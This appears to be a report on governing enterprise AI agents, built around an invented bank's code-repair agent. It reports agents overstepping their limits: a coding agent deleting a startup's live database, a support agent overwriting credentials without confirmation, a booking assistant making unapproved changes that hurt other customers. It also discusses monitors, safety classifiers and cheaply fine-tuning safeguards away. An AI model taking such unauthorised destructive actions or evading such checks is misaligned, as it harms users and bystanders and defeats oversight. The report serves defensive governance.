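But neither sample was random. Different people volunteered each month, and the share who made final purchasing decisions rose from 44% to 53%. The fall also appeared within that group, from 88% to 61%. But separate groups of respondents can't show a change inside any organisation, so Plumb goes too far in concluding from this that the surveyed organisations really did shift. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped from 31% to 59% in the same month. Large companies seldom adopt software that quickly, so it is more likely that different kinds of firms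 answered in August.

Earlier data support the same conclusion. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported in July that about two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed or planned unreviewed changes, though it may have calculated the share on a different base. The share then rose to 75% and fell to 56% within about three months. The July figure may have been high. It is reasonable to conclude that more than half of the agent-using firms among VentureBeat's respondents allow or plan these changes, but not that companies in general changed their minds over the summer.

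The August survey also gives a reason to be cautious about automated checks. In the past year, 61% of firms that test agents before release had at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. The figure doesn't measure how often this happens, since a single bad repair among the 36,500 that the bank's agent makes each year would put the bank in the 61%.

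### What does "out of scope" mean?

According to TechInformed, EMA's 65% combines the 29% of respondents who described a measurable impact on their organisation with the 36% who described a near miss that was caught before it caused material harm. More than half of that 65% therefore reported near misses. The report doesn't break the impacts down by type or severity, so a brief leak of unimportant data and a serious financial loss could count equally.

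The true share could also be higher. Firms can report only the behaviour they notice, and 47% of respondents had no automated, central inventory of their agents, so better monitoring would probably lead more firms to report an incident. The sample also isn't typical of all companies, since 71% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America and some firms were still evaluating agents.

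EMA's questions about everyday practice are more useful. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports in its headline that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% gave new agents only the access their tasks required. The same people answered both questions, so an unusual sample can't explain the gap. The answers don't fully contradict each other, because 38% started with broad access and reviewed it periodically, and some of those firms may have trimmed it since. Still, the confidence of the people in charge is evidently a poor guide to an agent's permissions.

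*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 32% of enterprises could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% needed hours and manual work. If the bank took three hours to stop its repair agent, the agent would take another 250 actions in that time, enough for twelve or thirteen repairs. About 46% of enterprises couldn't easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done over the previous 30 days, so they might struggle to find everything it had changed even after stopping it.

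According to TechInformed, EMA asked survey respondents what had happened to most of the agent pilots that didn't reach production. 19% said these were paused indefinitely, and 12% said they were discontinued or abandoned. Cequence Security states that 31% of agent pilots have been paused, discontinued or abandoned, but that figure is a share of respondents, and the share of pilots could be quite different.

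### Who reads the alerts?

The Splunk survey is the most direct evidence on whether anyone can act on a monitor's output. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents worked at organisations with no clear owner for AI monitoring. For 42%, the main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. An alert about the repair agent could reasonably go to the programmers who use it, the team that runs the servers or the security department, so the bank has to choose one in advance.

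These answers deserve more weight than a vendor's survey of executives usually does, because the respondents work in the operations and engineering teams that would handle much of the monitoring. The sample is also more than ten times the size of EMA's. Cisco benefits from the finding, but a company can appoint an owner without buying anything.

*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same survey, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. In the survey, 85% of respondents thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, while 58% said they could reliably catch it. Like EMA's 94%, the 58% comes from people rating their own abilities, so it may be too high. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built to watch AI.

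Cost may lead firms to record less. Monitoring cost more than the infrastructure it monitored at 57% of organisations, and half had received an unexpected bill for monitoring data that year. AWS lets customers set a sampling percentage for traces. A team with an unexpected bill has an obvious reason to lower that percentage, and the platform would still show that tracing was on.

None of these figures measures how many alerts people opened or how long they took to open them. A firm can have a good monitor and someone responsible for it, yet leave its alerts unread for weeks. A customer can easily check for this by sending a harmless test alert at an unannounced time and timing the response. A survey that collected the results of such tests would be more useful than one that measured respondents' confidence.

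### Agents outside the approved platform

Platform settings don't help with agents that aren't registered with the platform. In one survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. In another of the Alliance's surveys, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. These answers are partly guesses, because unregistered agents are hard to count, but they show that many firms know their own lists of agents are incomplete.

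Slow approval can make the problem worse. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for its *Reimagine 2026* report (summarised in Markovic 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). Some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. AWS has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a platform for building agents quickly, but it is plausible that slow reviews give teams an incentive to skip them.

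Microsoft advertises Agent 365 as managing all of an organisation's agents, wherever they were built or acquired, but according to its technical documentation, custom agents and those from other companies send activity records only if their developers connect them. The developers also choose what the records include. Agent 365 can scan connected outside platforms and add the agents it finds to its register. Microsoft says these can include agents from Manus and Genspark. The bank would then know that a registered agent exists, but may still have no record of its actions.

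Agents on employees' computers are harder to find. In May, Microsoft announced tools to detect them on Windows devices, starting with OpenClaw, an agent that people can run locally. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent and Claude Code were to follow. Customers in an early-access programme could see which devices ran OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it. The tools help a company that manages all its Windows computers, but they don't cover a programmer's personal laptop.

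Suppose one of the bank's programmers runs a repair agent on a laptop under her own account without waiting for approval. Copilot Studio, AgentCore and the bank's gateway record nothing. The code repository still requires a colleague to approve the agent's changes, because it applies that rule to every account. The bank should therefore put its strictest limits in the systems that agents need to reach, where they also apply to unregistered agents.

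Abandoned pilots need attention for the same reason. According to Mascellino, EMA found that many stalled projects had received credentials and access to live systems that nobody later revoked. If every credential expired after 30 days unless renewed, a forgotten agent would lose its access automatically.

### Firms that set limits well

The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts its AI projects by risk before they start. Rafael Cavalcanti, its chief data officer, built a classification tree based on whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. Our invented bank's repair agent runs live and changes payment software while most of the staff are asleep, so it would presumably need strict controls. An agent that summarises canteen feedback once a week could start almost immediately,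 so its builder would have less reason to avoid the process.

One of Bradesco's own executives described this system, and Markovic gives no figures on how well it works. But it sets the controls before a project team faces a deadline. The AWS report recommends that firms start with human approval, give an agent more freedom once it has proved reliable, and keep the option of reducing that freedom. It also recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because an agent can misinterpret or work around rules in its instructions.

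The surveys contain good news that their headlines omit. About 65 of EMA's 202 respondents said they could contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes. More than half required and enforced a unique identity for every agent, which lets a firm cut off one agent without stopping the others. Teams in the Splunk survey were least willing to let agents write new code, and about a quarter never did. These are all self-reports, but they come from large samples of working firms and describe ordinary measures that other firms could copy.

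Many firms also adjust human review to the risk. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that The Paypers covered, 53% let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and required a person to review riskier actions. When an agent went beyond its defined scope, 38% required human approval, 24% required a log entry and only 11% blocked the action automatically.

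## What happens when agents work through old systems and outside integrators?

A company can block an agent's action, or ask a person to approve it, only if some system can recognise the agent and tell what it is about to do. Many firms run important operations on software written long before agents existed, which often can't do either. An integrator that connects an agent to that software also adds its own programs and records.

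### What old systems lack

Suppose our bank keeps its accounts in a ledger system from the 1990s, which clerks use through a text screen. About one in ten build failures happens because a currency code in the payments program no longer matches the ledger, so the repair agent needs to look up codes in the ledger. The ledger has no interface for other programs, so the quickest solution is to let the agent read the screen as an image and type as a clerk would. The agent logs in as NIGHT01, an account that twelve night-shift clerks already share.

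| What controls rely on | What the ledger has | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each user | One account for the night shift | The bank can't cut off the agent's account without locking out twelve clerks |
| Narrow permissions | One role that can read and change everything | An agent sent to look up a code can alter it |
| An interface for programs | A screen | A monitor gets keystrokes instead of a named request |
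| Logs that tell an agent from a person | Account name, time and record number | Nobody can tell from the log who made a change |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, describes the same problems in real companies. People commonly share their passwords with agents. Companies still use broad permissions tied to job roles, partly because of legacy technology. An agent that runs on a programmer's computer under the programmer's account can impersonate them. NIST drew the post from public comments and talks with industry, so it is a good guide to practitioners' concerns, but it has no figures on how common each problem is.

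A shared account weakens monitoring even if the log is complete. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that harmful actions under a trusted identity leave logs that look legitimate. Detection software usually flags behavior that departs from an account's normal past activity. Because twelve clerks with different jobs share NIGHT01, almost any action on that account looks normal.

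The sandbox also becomes less precise. The bank can add the ledger's address to the allowlist or leave it off, but the firewall can't let the agent look up a code while blocking it from changing one, because both are keystrokes sent over the same connection. Once the agent is past the firewall, only the ledger's own permissions limit it, and those permissions let NIGHT01 change everything.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) offers a test of whether a company can enforce a rule while an agent is working. The company must be able to observe the event in time, the rule must be clear enough for a program to apply, and stepping in must not ruin the task. If any condition fails, the company can still check afterwards if its records let it reconstruct what happened. If it can neither observe nor reconstruct the key facts, it has to rely mainly on decisions made beforehand, such as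 whether to connect the agent at all. Koch and Wellbrock built the test from 24 existing sources and ran no experiments, so it helps to sort rules but doesn't prove that any control works.

The table applies the test to a simple rule, that the agent must not change currency codes.

| How the agent reaches the ledger | Can the bank block a forbidden change? | Can it show afterwards who made the change? |
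|---|---|---|
| Named requests, under its own account | Yes | Yes |
| The screen, under its own account | Yes, if the ledger can make the account read-only | Yes |
| The screen, under NIGHT01 | Only if a monitor can interpret each screen in time | Not from the ledger's log |

The harness's record of the agent's keystrokes would help in the last case. But if the ledger records times only to the minute and two clerks were editing codes in that minute, the bank still might not be able to prove who made the change. Giving the agent a separate account is therefore worthwhile even if the bank can't improve anything else.

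### Factories, power stations and water plants

Some of the oldest systems control physical equipment, where a wrong command can injure people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber security agency CISA wrote with partners in the US and six other countries, covers AI in these settings. Much of the equipment lacks standard data formats and has little computing power to spare. An AI system may also respond too slowly for the process it controls, and checking each command first would add to the delay.

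CISA's most useful recommendation is to push data out of the industrial network, so that the AI system never has standing access to that network. A water plant could send pump readings to an office server every minute, and an agent there could predict which pump will fail next. The agent would have no connection that let it stop a pump. CISA notes that companies typically already use language models in their business networks, potentially on exported data, so the recommendation would change little for many of them.

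Where AI does control equipment, CISA wants a person involved and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual operation. It also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Returning to manual operation works only if the staff still have the skills to do it, and CISA warns that people who rely on AI lose them. A plant that counts on this fallback has to pay for regular practice.

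### What an integrator adds

Now suppose the bank hires an integrator to do the job properly. The integrator leaves the repair agent in place and adds a second agent, built on another company's model, that does nothing but operate the ledger's screen. A connector from a third supplier links that agent to the ledger. During the payments repair, the first agent asks the second to check a currency code, and the second changes the code by mistake. These are the records of that step:

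| Part | Who runs it | What its record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Repair agent's harness | Bank | 02:12:40 UTC: request to check a currency code |
| Screen agent's harness | Integrator | 03:12:52: pressed F6, then Enter |
| Connector | Third supplier | Connection open for 38 seconds |
| Ledger | Bank | 03:13: NIGHT01 changed record 7716 |

Each record is accurate, but nobody can explain the mistake from any one of them. An investigator has to get records from three companies and notice that one clock runs on UTC, an hour behind the bank's local time. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs can make it hard to work out which part caused an error or to assign responsibility for it. Even a single agent's logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured.

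A monitor has the same difficulty as the investigator, and less time. The bank tuned its monitor on the repair agent's harness, which records named tools and file paths, so the monitor can recognise a command that deletes a folder. The screen agent's record contains keystrokes such as "F6", which might save a record on one screen and delete it on another. The monitor could flag every keystroke or none. If ten repairs a day each need a lookup of 30 keystrokes, flagging every keystroke would produce 300 alerts a day, which would take 25 hours to review at five minutes each.

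The integrator can fix much of this by having its harness record the screen's name, the field, the old and new values, and a job number that every part passes on. The bank should ask for this before signing, because the integrator has little reason to do it after delivery. The ledger probably has nowhere to store a job number, so its entry would still have to be matched by time.

Testing each agent separately doesn't show whether the combination is safe. Telukunta and colleagues argue that assurance for one agent doesn't extend to a group, and they classify 82% of documented agent failures in live use as spanning more than one layer of their framework. That figure depends on how they defined the layers, and companies publish only some of their failures. Still, the mistake at the bank is consistent with their argument, because the repair agent made a reasonable request and a test of that agent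 alone would have found nothing wrong.

Telukunta and colleagues also point out that agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same way. If an integrator sells the bank a working agent and a reviewing agent, the bank should ask which model each one uses, because two products with different names may make the same mistake about a currency code.

The parties need to divide responsibility as carefully as they divide the records. CISA advises owners of industrial systems to agree on roles with the AI system's maker, the equipment supplier and any integrator, much as customers already do with cloud companies. It also recommends contracts that require suppliers to describe the AI features in their products. The customer should be able to turn those features off. CISA also asks suppliers to warn customers if they discover that the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action.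 In our example, the model's developer might learn that the model misreads function keys, but it has no contract with the bank, so the warning has to go through the integrator, which may have finished the job a year earlier.

Added components can also bring more access than anyone intended. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical cases, a company adds a scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing the component's permissions, and an attacker who takes over the component eventually reaches billing and refunds. The company had granted broad access at start-up, and the system relied on that decision instead of checking each request. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, which is somewhat less convenient for the integrator because somebody has to review every update.

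### Three incidents

Good public accounts of agents damaging their users' own systems are rare, and the three below differ in quality. The first involves PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, and its cloud host, Railway. The second comes from one Railway user's forum post. In the third, the parties disagree about whether an agent was to blame.

| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway user, June 2026 | Mastiff, a Swedish TV producer, reported in October 2026 |
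|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Everything in the customer's Railway account | Create storage, replace credentials and deploy | Reportedly had access to the server; exact permissions not public |
| What was missing or failed | A narrower token, a confirmation step and a delay before deletion | User confirmation | A working backup |
| Loss | Live database, and a 30-hour outage | Working storage credentials overwritten | The finished edit of a whole season |
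| Recovery | Railway recovered the data | The agent asked the user for the original credentials | Staff have to edit the season again from raw footage |

PocketOS is the best documented of the three, because both the customer and the host published accounts. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database in one call. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and one call could delete both without confirmation.

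Railway largely agrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab explains that Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but an older API endpoint deleted volumes immediately. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have kept the agent out of the live one.

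Early reports that the backups were gone were wrong. The deletion had made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that PocketOS got its data back. But a backup is much less useful if the customer can't find it during an outage, and PocketOS had by then spent time rebuilding records by hand.

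The June incident involved Railway's own support agent. In *Incident Report*, murphycrews describes asking it for help with a service that kept failing to start. The agent wrongly concluded that the service had no storage, created some, replaced the existing credentials and deployed the result without asking. Abdelwahab had written that this agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. Either the review failed or Railway didn't count replacing a credential as destructive. This is one customer's account, but it suggests asking suppliers that promise to review destructive actions what they count as destructive.

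The Swedish case is the weakest evidence about agents. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relays a newspaper report that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server before the season vanished. The broadcaster's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed human error and denied that an agent had acted independently. The broadcaster postponed the premiere from 22 November to the following year. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, and a working backup would have saved the season no matter who deleted it. If the agent had its own account, the server's log could probably settle the dispute.

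### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and listing it in a register. Systems should then refuse any agent that isn't listed. At the bank, giving the agent its own account, REPAIR01, would let an administrator stop it at 3:10 a.m. while the clerks kept working.

The main drawback is upkeep. If the bank has fifty agents and each needs an account on twenty systems, somebody has to review 1,000 accounts and close those no longer in use. Some old systems may also limit the number of accounts or charge for each one. A bank that can't get another account from the ledger's supplier could move the clerks' work to other existing accounts and leave NIGHT01 to the agent.

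Giving agents separate identities is hardest when they belong to someone else. NIST says that a business has little or no control over the identity of its customers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. In August, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported that an assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to get its user into classes. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The damage fell on the gym and its other customers, who had not chosen to use the agent.

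Official standards for agent identity are unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a possible NIST project. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses. The project was still taking comments in November. But NIST says companies can start with existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program receive limited access without learning the user's password.

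Credentials should also expire quickly. A permanent key works for anyone who obtains it, and NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. The bank's agent takes about 14 minutes per repair, so the bank could issue a credential that lasts 20 minutes and opens only the repository under repair. A thief who found it in the logs the next day couldn't use it. But the bank would then depend on a service that issues a hundred credentials a day, and if that service failed overnight, repairs would stop until someone fixed it.

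A short token lifetime does little to protect against the agent itself. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a 20-minute token with the same broad permissions would have allowed it too. If a company has time to improve only one property of its tokens, narrowing their permissions is probably the better choice.

The ledger can't use such tokens, because it accepts only a name and a password. The bank could store the password in a vault that changes it after every use. This works for REPAIR01, but on a shared account each change would lock out the twelve clerks, so the bank has to separate the accounts first.

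### Gateways and reversible operations

A gateway in front of the ledger could supply most of what the ledger lacks. The bank would write the gateway as a small program that accepts one request, "look up this currency code", and enters the necessary keystrokes itself. The agent would never handle the ledger's password or use its screen. The gateway would record which agent made the request, for which job, and what the ledger returned. The bank's monitor could also read a named request instead of a keystroke like "F6".

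Someone has to build the gateway and repair it whenever the supplier moves a field on the screen. The gateway also holds the ledger's password, so the bank has to protect it at least as well as the ledger. The gateway restricts the agent only if the firewall blocks every other route from the sandbox to the ledger. It suits a few repeated tasks. If the agent needed two hundred different screens, the bank would essentially be writing a new interface for the whole ledger, and might do better to replace the ledger. In a factory, the gateway may add more delay than the equipment can tolerate.

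A simpler option for lookups follows CISA's advice on industrial data. The ledger could export its currency codes to a file every night for the agent to read, so the agent would need no access to the ledger. The codes could be up to a day old, which hardly matters for a list that changes a few times a year, but a nightly export wouldn't work for account balances.

Reversible operations limit the damage when other measures fail. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour hold to deletions by programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. The hold has confused some customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw that a volume was still visible, assumed the deletion had failed, and kept repeating the command. In another thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a user asked for immediate removal, and Railway's support bot replied that nobody could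 shorten the wait. This is inconvenient for customers who really want their data gone, but it prevents an agent from bypassing the hold.

An old system may have no undo function, though the bank can sometimes add one outside it. The gateway could save the old value of a record before changing it, and the bank could copy the whole ledger every night. Restoring last night's copy would also erase the clerks' work since then, so the bank would want to restore single records where it can. It should also keep the copies somewhere the agent can't access with its credentials. The bank should practise restoring them too, since Mastiff evidently didn't learn that its backup didn't work until it needed it.

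Such measures can't undo every action. The bank can correct a currency code, but it can't retrieve a payment that another bank has already paid out, or source code that has reached a stranger's server. The Australian Signals Directorate wants a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The bank should keep the list of those actions short, because reviewers tire. It should also hold any payment the agent's work could trigger until someone has read the repair.

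The Australian guidance goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out repairing a payments program with access to the ledger. Few banks are likely to give up such a useful agent, but ours could follow the advice in part by letting the agent repair internal tools freely and giving it only the exported file of currency codes when it works on payments.

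## Which controls remain when the customer runs an open-weight model?

The limits the bank sets in its ledger, repository and firewall work no matter which company trained the model. So far, another company has usually run the model and could check or refuse the agent's requests. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company can do either, so the bank keeps only the controls it operates itself and has to replace the others.

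### What the developer can no longer do

When the payments build fails at 3:10 a.m., the harness now sends the error report to a server in the bank's own data centre. The developer never receives the request, so it can't check it for misuse, whatever its retention rules are. The bank has no account that the developer could suspend. The developer may be able to enforce its licence in court, but not in time to stop tonight's repair. If the developer discovers a fault in the model, it can publish a corrected version, but this helps only the customers who notice and install it.

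The bank also has less assurance that the model will refuse harmful requests and keep to its instructions. Developers train most commercial models to do both, but anyone who holds the parameters can change this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models published in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China estimated that stripping the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. According to the report's figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), spending about $4,400 cut the refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

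Those figures measure how the model responds to harmful requests. They don't measure how much fine-tuning changes an agent's behaviour during legitimate work, which matters more to the bank.

The bank has no reason to pay for such a change, but it could unknowingly download an altered model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March, people had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The bank should download the model from the original developer and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. Fine-tuning the model on the bank's own past repairs might also accidentally weaken its restraint, so the bank should repeat its safety tests after each round.

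An unaltered copy needs testing too. The security research firm Irregular found that Zhipu's model GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse. That is compatible with a 95% refusal rate, because a model can refuse most plain requests and still comply easily under pressure.

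### What still works

The sandbox, the repository's review rule and the agent's narrow credential stay the same when the model changes. Ansari notes that controls outside a model can persist even after fine-tuning removes the ones inside it.

Some of these controls can become stricter because the harness no longer has to reach a developer's endpoint over the internet. If the bank also hosts its own code repository and copies of outside packages, it can cut the whole repair system off from the internet, so no source code leaves in model requests.

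A gateway in front of the model server can record every request and response, and a monitor there can hold back a tool request before the harness receives it. The bank can also switch off the model server, which cuts off instructions to every agent that depends on it. Commands already running in a sandbox would continue, so the night staff need a way to stop those too.

The bank has to replace the safety classifiers that run at the developer's endpoint, and it needs someone who can maintain a model server.

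### Which businesses run these models?

The two House committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models, using three companies as case studies. The details in the table come from Bot Mutiny's account of the committees' report.

| Company | Model | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | Runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
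| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | A base model from Moonshot AI | Built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on it |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families, each with computing costs of at least $5,000 | Uses them in several systems, one of which could take six months to move to another model |

These facts are more reliable than the report's broader warnings because most of them come from the companies' own documents and answers. The chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, and they call the three companies illustrative, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. According to the report, Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year, but downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test might download the same model a hundred times a day, and a bank might download it once and use it for years.

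Spending isn't a reliable guide either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Without a contract, a developer that finds a fault in its model has no obvious duty to tell the companies using it, and may not know that they use it.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. In the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Firms still use American open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, so counting only those that use Chinese models would understate how many have taken on the developer's former duties.

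The Anysphere case shows that a customer may not know where its model came from. Composer 2's origin became public only after an independent developer identified its base model. If the bank's programmers had used Composer 2, the bank's security team might have searched for known faults under the wrong name. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The bank could ask for one in its next software contract without waiting for a law.

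### The same model on a cloud service

A cloud provider can also host an open-weight model for the customer. Amazon Bedrock offers gpt-oss as a service, and AWS exempts it from the retention rule that applies to OpenAI's other models. The table compares three ways for the bank to use an OpenAI model.

| | Closed OpenAI model on Bedrock | gpt-oss on Bedrock | gpt-oss on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
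| What AWS keeps for later abuse detection | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, unless the bank has an exemption | Nothing under the special rule for OpenAI's models | Nothing |
| Automated abuse detection | AWS may run it | AWS may run it | Only if the bank runs it |
| Who can refuse further requests | AWS | AWS | The bank |
| Who secures the model server | AWS | AWS | The bank |
| Does OpenAI receive retained traffic? | No | No | No |

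AWS gives no reason for the exemption. It may have decided that retention would achieve little, since anyone could avoid it by downloading gpt-oss and running it elsewhere.

Whether a model is open and who hosts it therefore affect different controls. Moving from a closed model to gpt-oss on Bedrock ends the 30-day retention of flagged traffic, but AWS can still suspend the bank's access. Once the bank runs gpt-oss on its own machines, no outside company can suspend its access to the model. OpenAI's position hardly changes, because AWS doesn't share retained traffic from the closed models with OpenAI either.

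The bank could also rent an ordinary server from AWS and install gpt-oss on it. AWS would then supply the computer and the bank would operate the endpoint, much as in the right-hand column. You therefore can't tell which company can check requests just from knowing that a model runs "in the cloud". Airbnb, for example, runs its Qwen models on a US service provider's infrastructure, and whether that provider can read the requests depends on the service it sells.

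### How well do customers secure their own model servers?

The best evidence concerns Ollama, a popular free program for running models. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the public internet daily for a year, ending in February 2026, for Ollama servers that would respond to anyone. On the last day they found 16,059, 53% more than on the first.

Ollama has no built-in login. The standard installation accepts connections only from the same computer, which is safe for a programmer working alone. But the official container version, started with the usual command, also accepts connections from other machines. Unless a firewall blocks those connections, anyone who finds the server may be able to use the model, delete it or add another.

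Owners seldom repaired the servers that Xu and colleagues found. For five known security flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded at the same address. These figures may overstate owners' neglect, because half of all addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so many disappeared before anyone could have upgraded them, and some owners probably installed a new version at a new address. But about one address in ten was reachable on at least 90 days, so those servers were probably not brief tests.

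These results don't show how most companies run models. The scan couldn't find servers behind a firewall, where a bank's should be, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other serving programs such as vLLM. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports an earlier scan that covered 15 serving programs and found 320,102 public services. Many of them used insecure connections or let strangers perform critical operations without logging in. So the problem extends beyond Ollama, though the share of business servers affected is unknown.

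The bank should make the repair agent's model server accept requests only from the bank's gateway, and require a login there. A firewall around the whole bank wouldn't be enough. If every machine on the internal network can reach the server, a programmer's unregistered agent can use the model without passing the gateway or monitor. The bank should also assign someone to install security updates, which AWS does on Bedrock.

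Cloud and hosting companies could help by scanning their own networks for exposed Ollama servers and warning the customers who run them, without reading any prompts. The five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to such companies.

### Can a free classifier replace the developer's?

The bank can download a safety classifier as easily as the agent's model. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, sort text into fixed categories of harm. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares open classifiers, lists neither as supporting categories that the customer defines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a more flexible classifier, which reads a policy written by the customer along with the text it judges. The bank could write a policy against disabling security tests or loosening permissions, and change it the same day if it caused too many false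 alarms.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller one. These numbers look worse than they are because the classifier had to apply several policies to each text, and a text counted as correct only if it got every policy right. A classifier that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2% on the same test, and the company's internal classifier scored 52.2%.

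Most published tests of these classifiers use chatbot conversations, where the harm is in the words. In an agent's record, a command such as "delete this folder" can be harmless or disastrous depending on the folder. The table shows results for chatbot answers from *RealGuard* (2026) alongside results for agents from *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot column gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful answers a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

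| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful chatbot answers (F1) | Complete agent records (accuracy) | Single agent actions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 65 | 47% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 79 to 81, depending on strictness | 55% | 76% |
| StepGuard | 4 billion | Not reported | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4, a closed general model | Not public | Not reported | 83% | 81% |

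On complete agent records, the two chatbot classifiers did about as well as chance. Their scores on single actions look better, but accuracy can mislead when most actions are safe. In one of the two tests behind the last column, Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe actions and still scored about 71%. Before relying on any classifier, the bank should ask what share of unsafe actions it catches.

StepGuard did better because Zheng and colleagues trained it on agents' actions, including pairs of safe and unsafe actions in the same situation. When it checked the tool calls of an open-weight Qwen agent, attacks through hostile instructions succeeded 77% less often, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. This is encouraging for customers who run everything themselves, but StepGuard's developers ran the tests, mostly on simulated tasks, and the attacks resembled sabotage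 by an outsider more than a mistake in a payments program. StepGuard would probably approve the faulty rounding line, since the edit looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know how the bank rounds transfers.

According to OpenAI's own report, specialised classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The report also found that gpt-oss-safeguard tended to follow its main instructions less reliably than the original gpt-oss models when other text contradicted them, which matters for a monitor that reads text from an untrusted agent.

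### What it takes to run one

The hardware requirements are modest. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. StepGuard has a fifth as many parameters.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a team that wanted each check in its live product to take under 100 milliseconds. Models served by other companies couldn't meet that limit consistently because of network and serving delays, so the team ran open-weight models on its own servers. Two of the five it compared there met the limit, with typical times of 81 and 95 milliseconds, while the slowest took 170.

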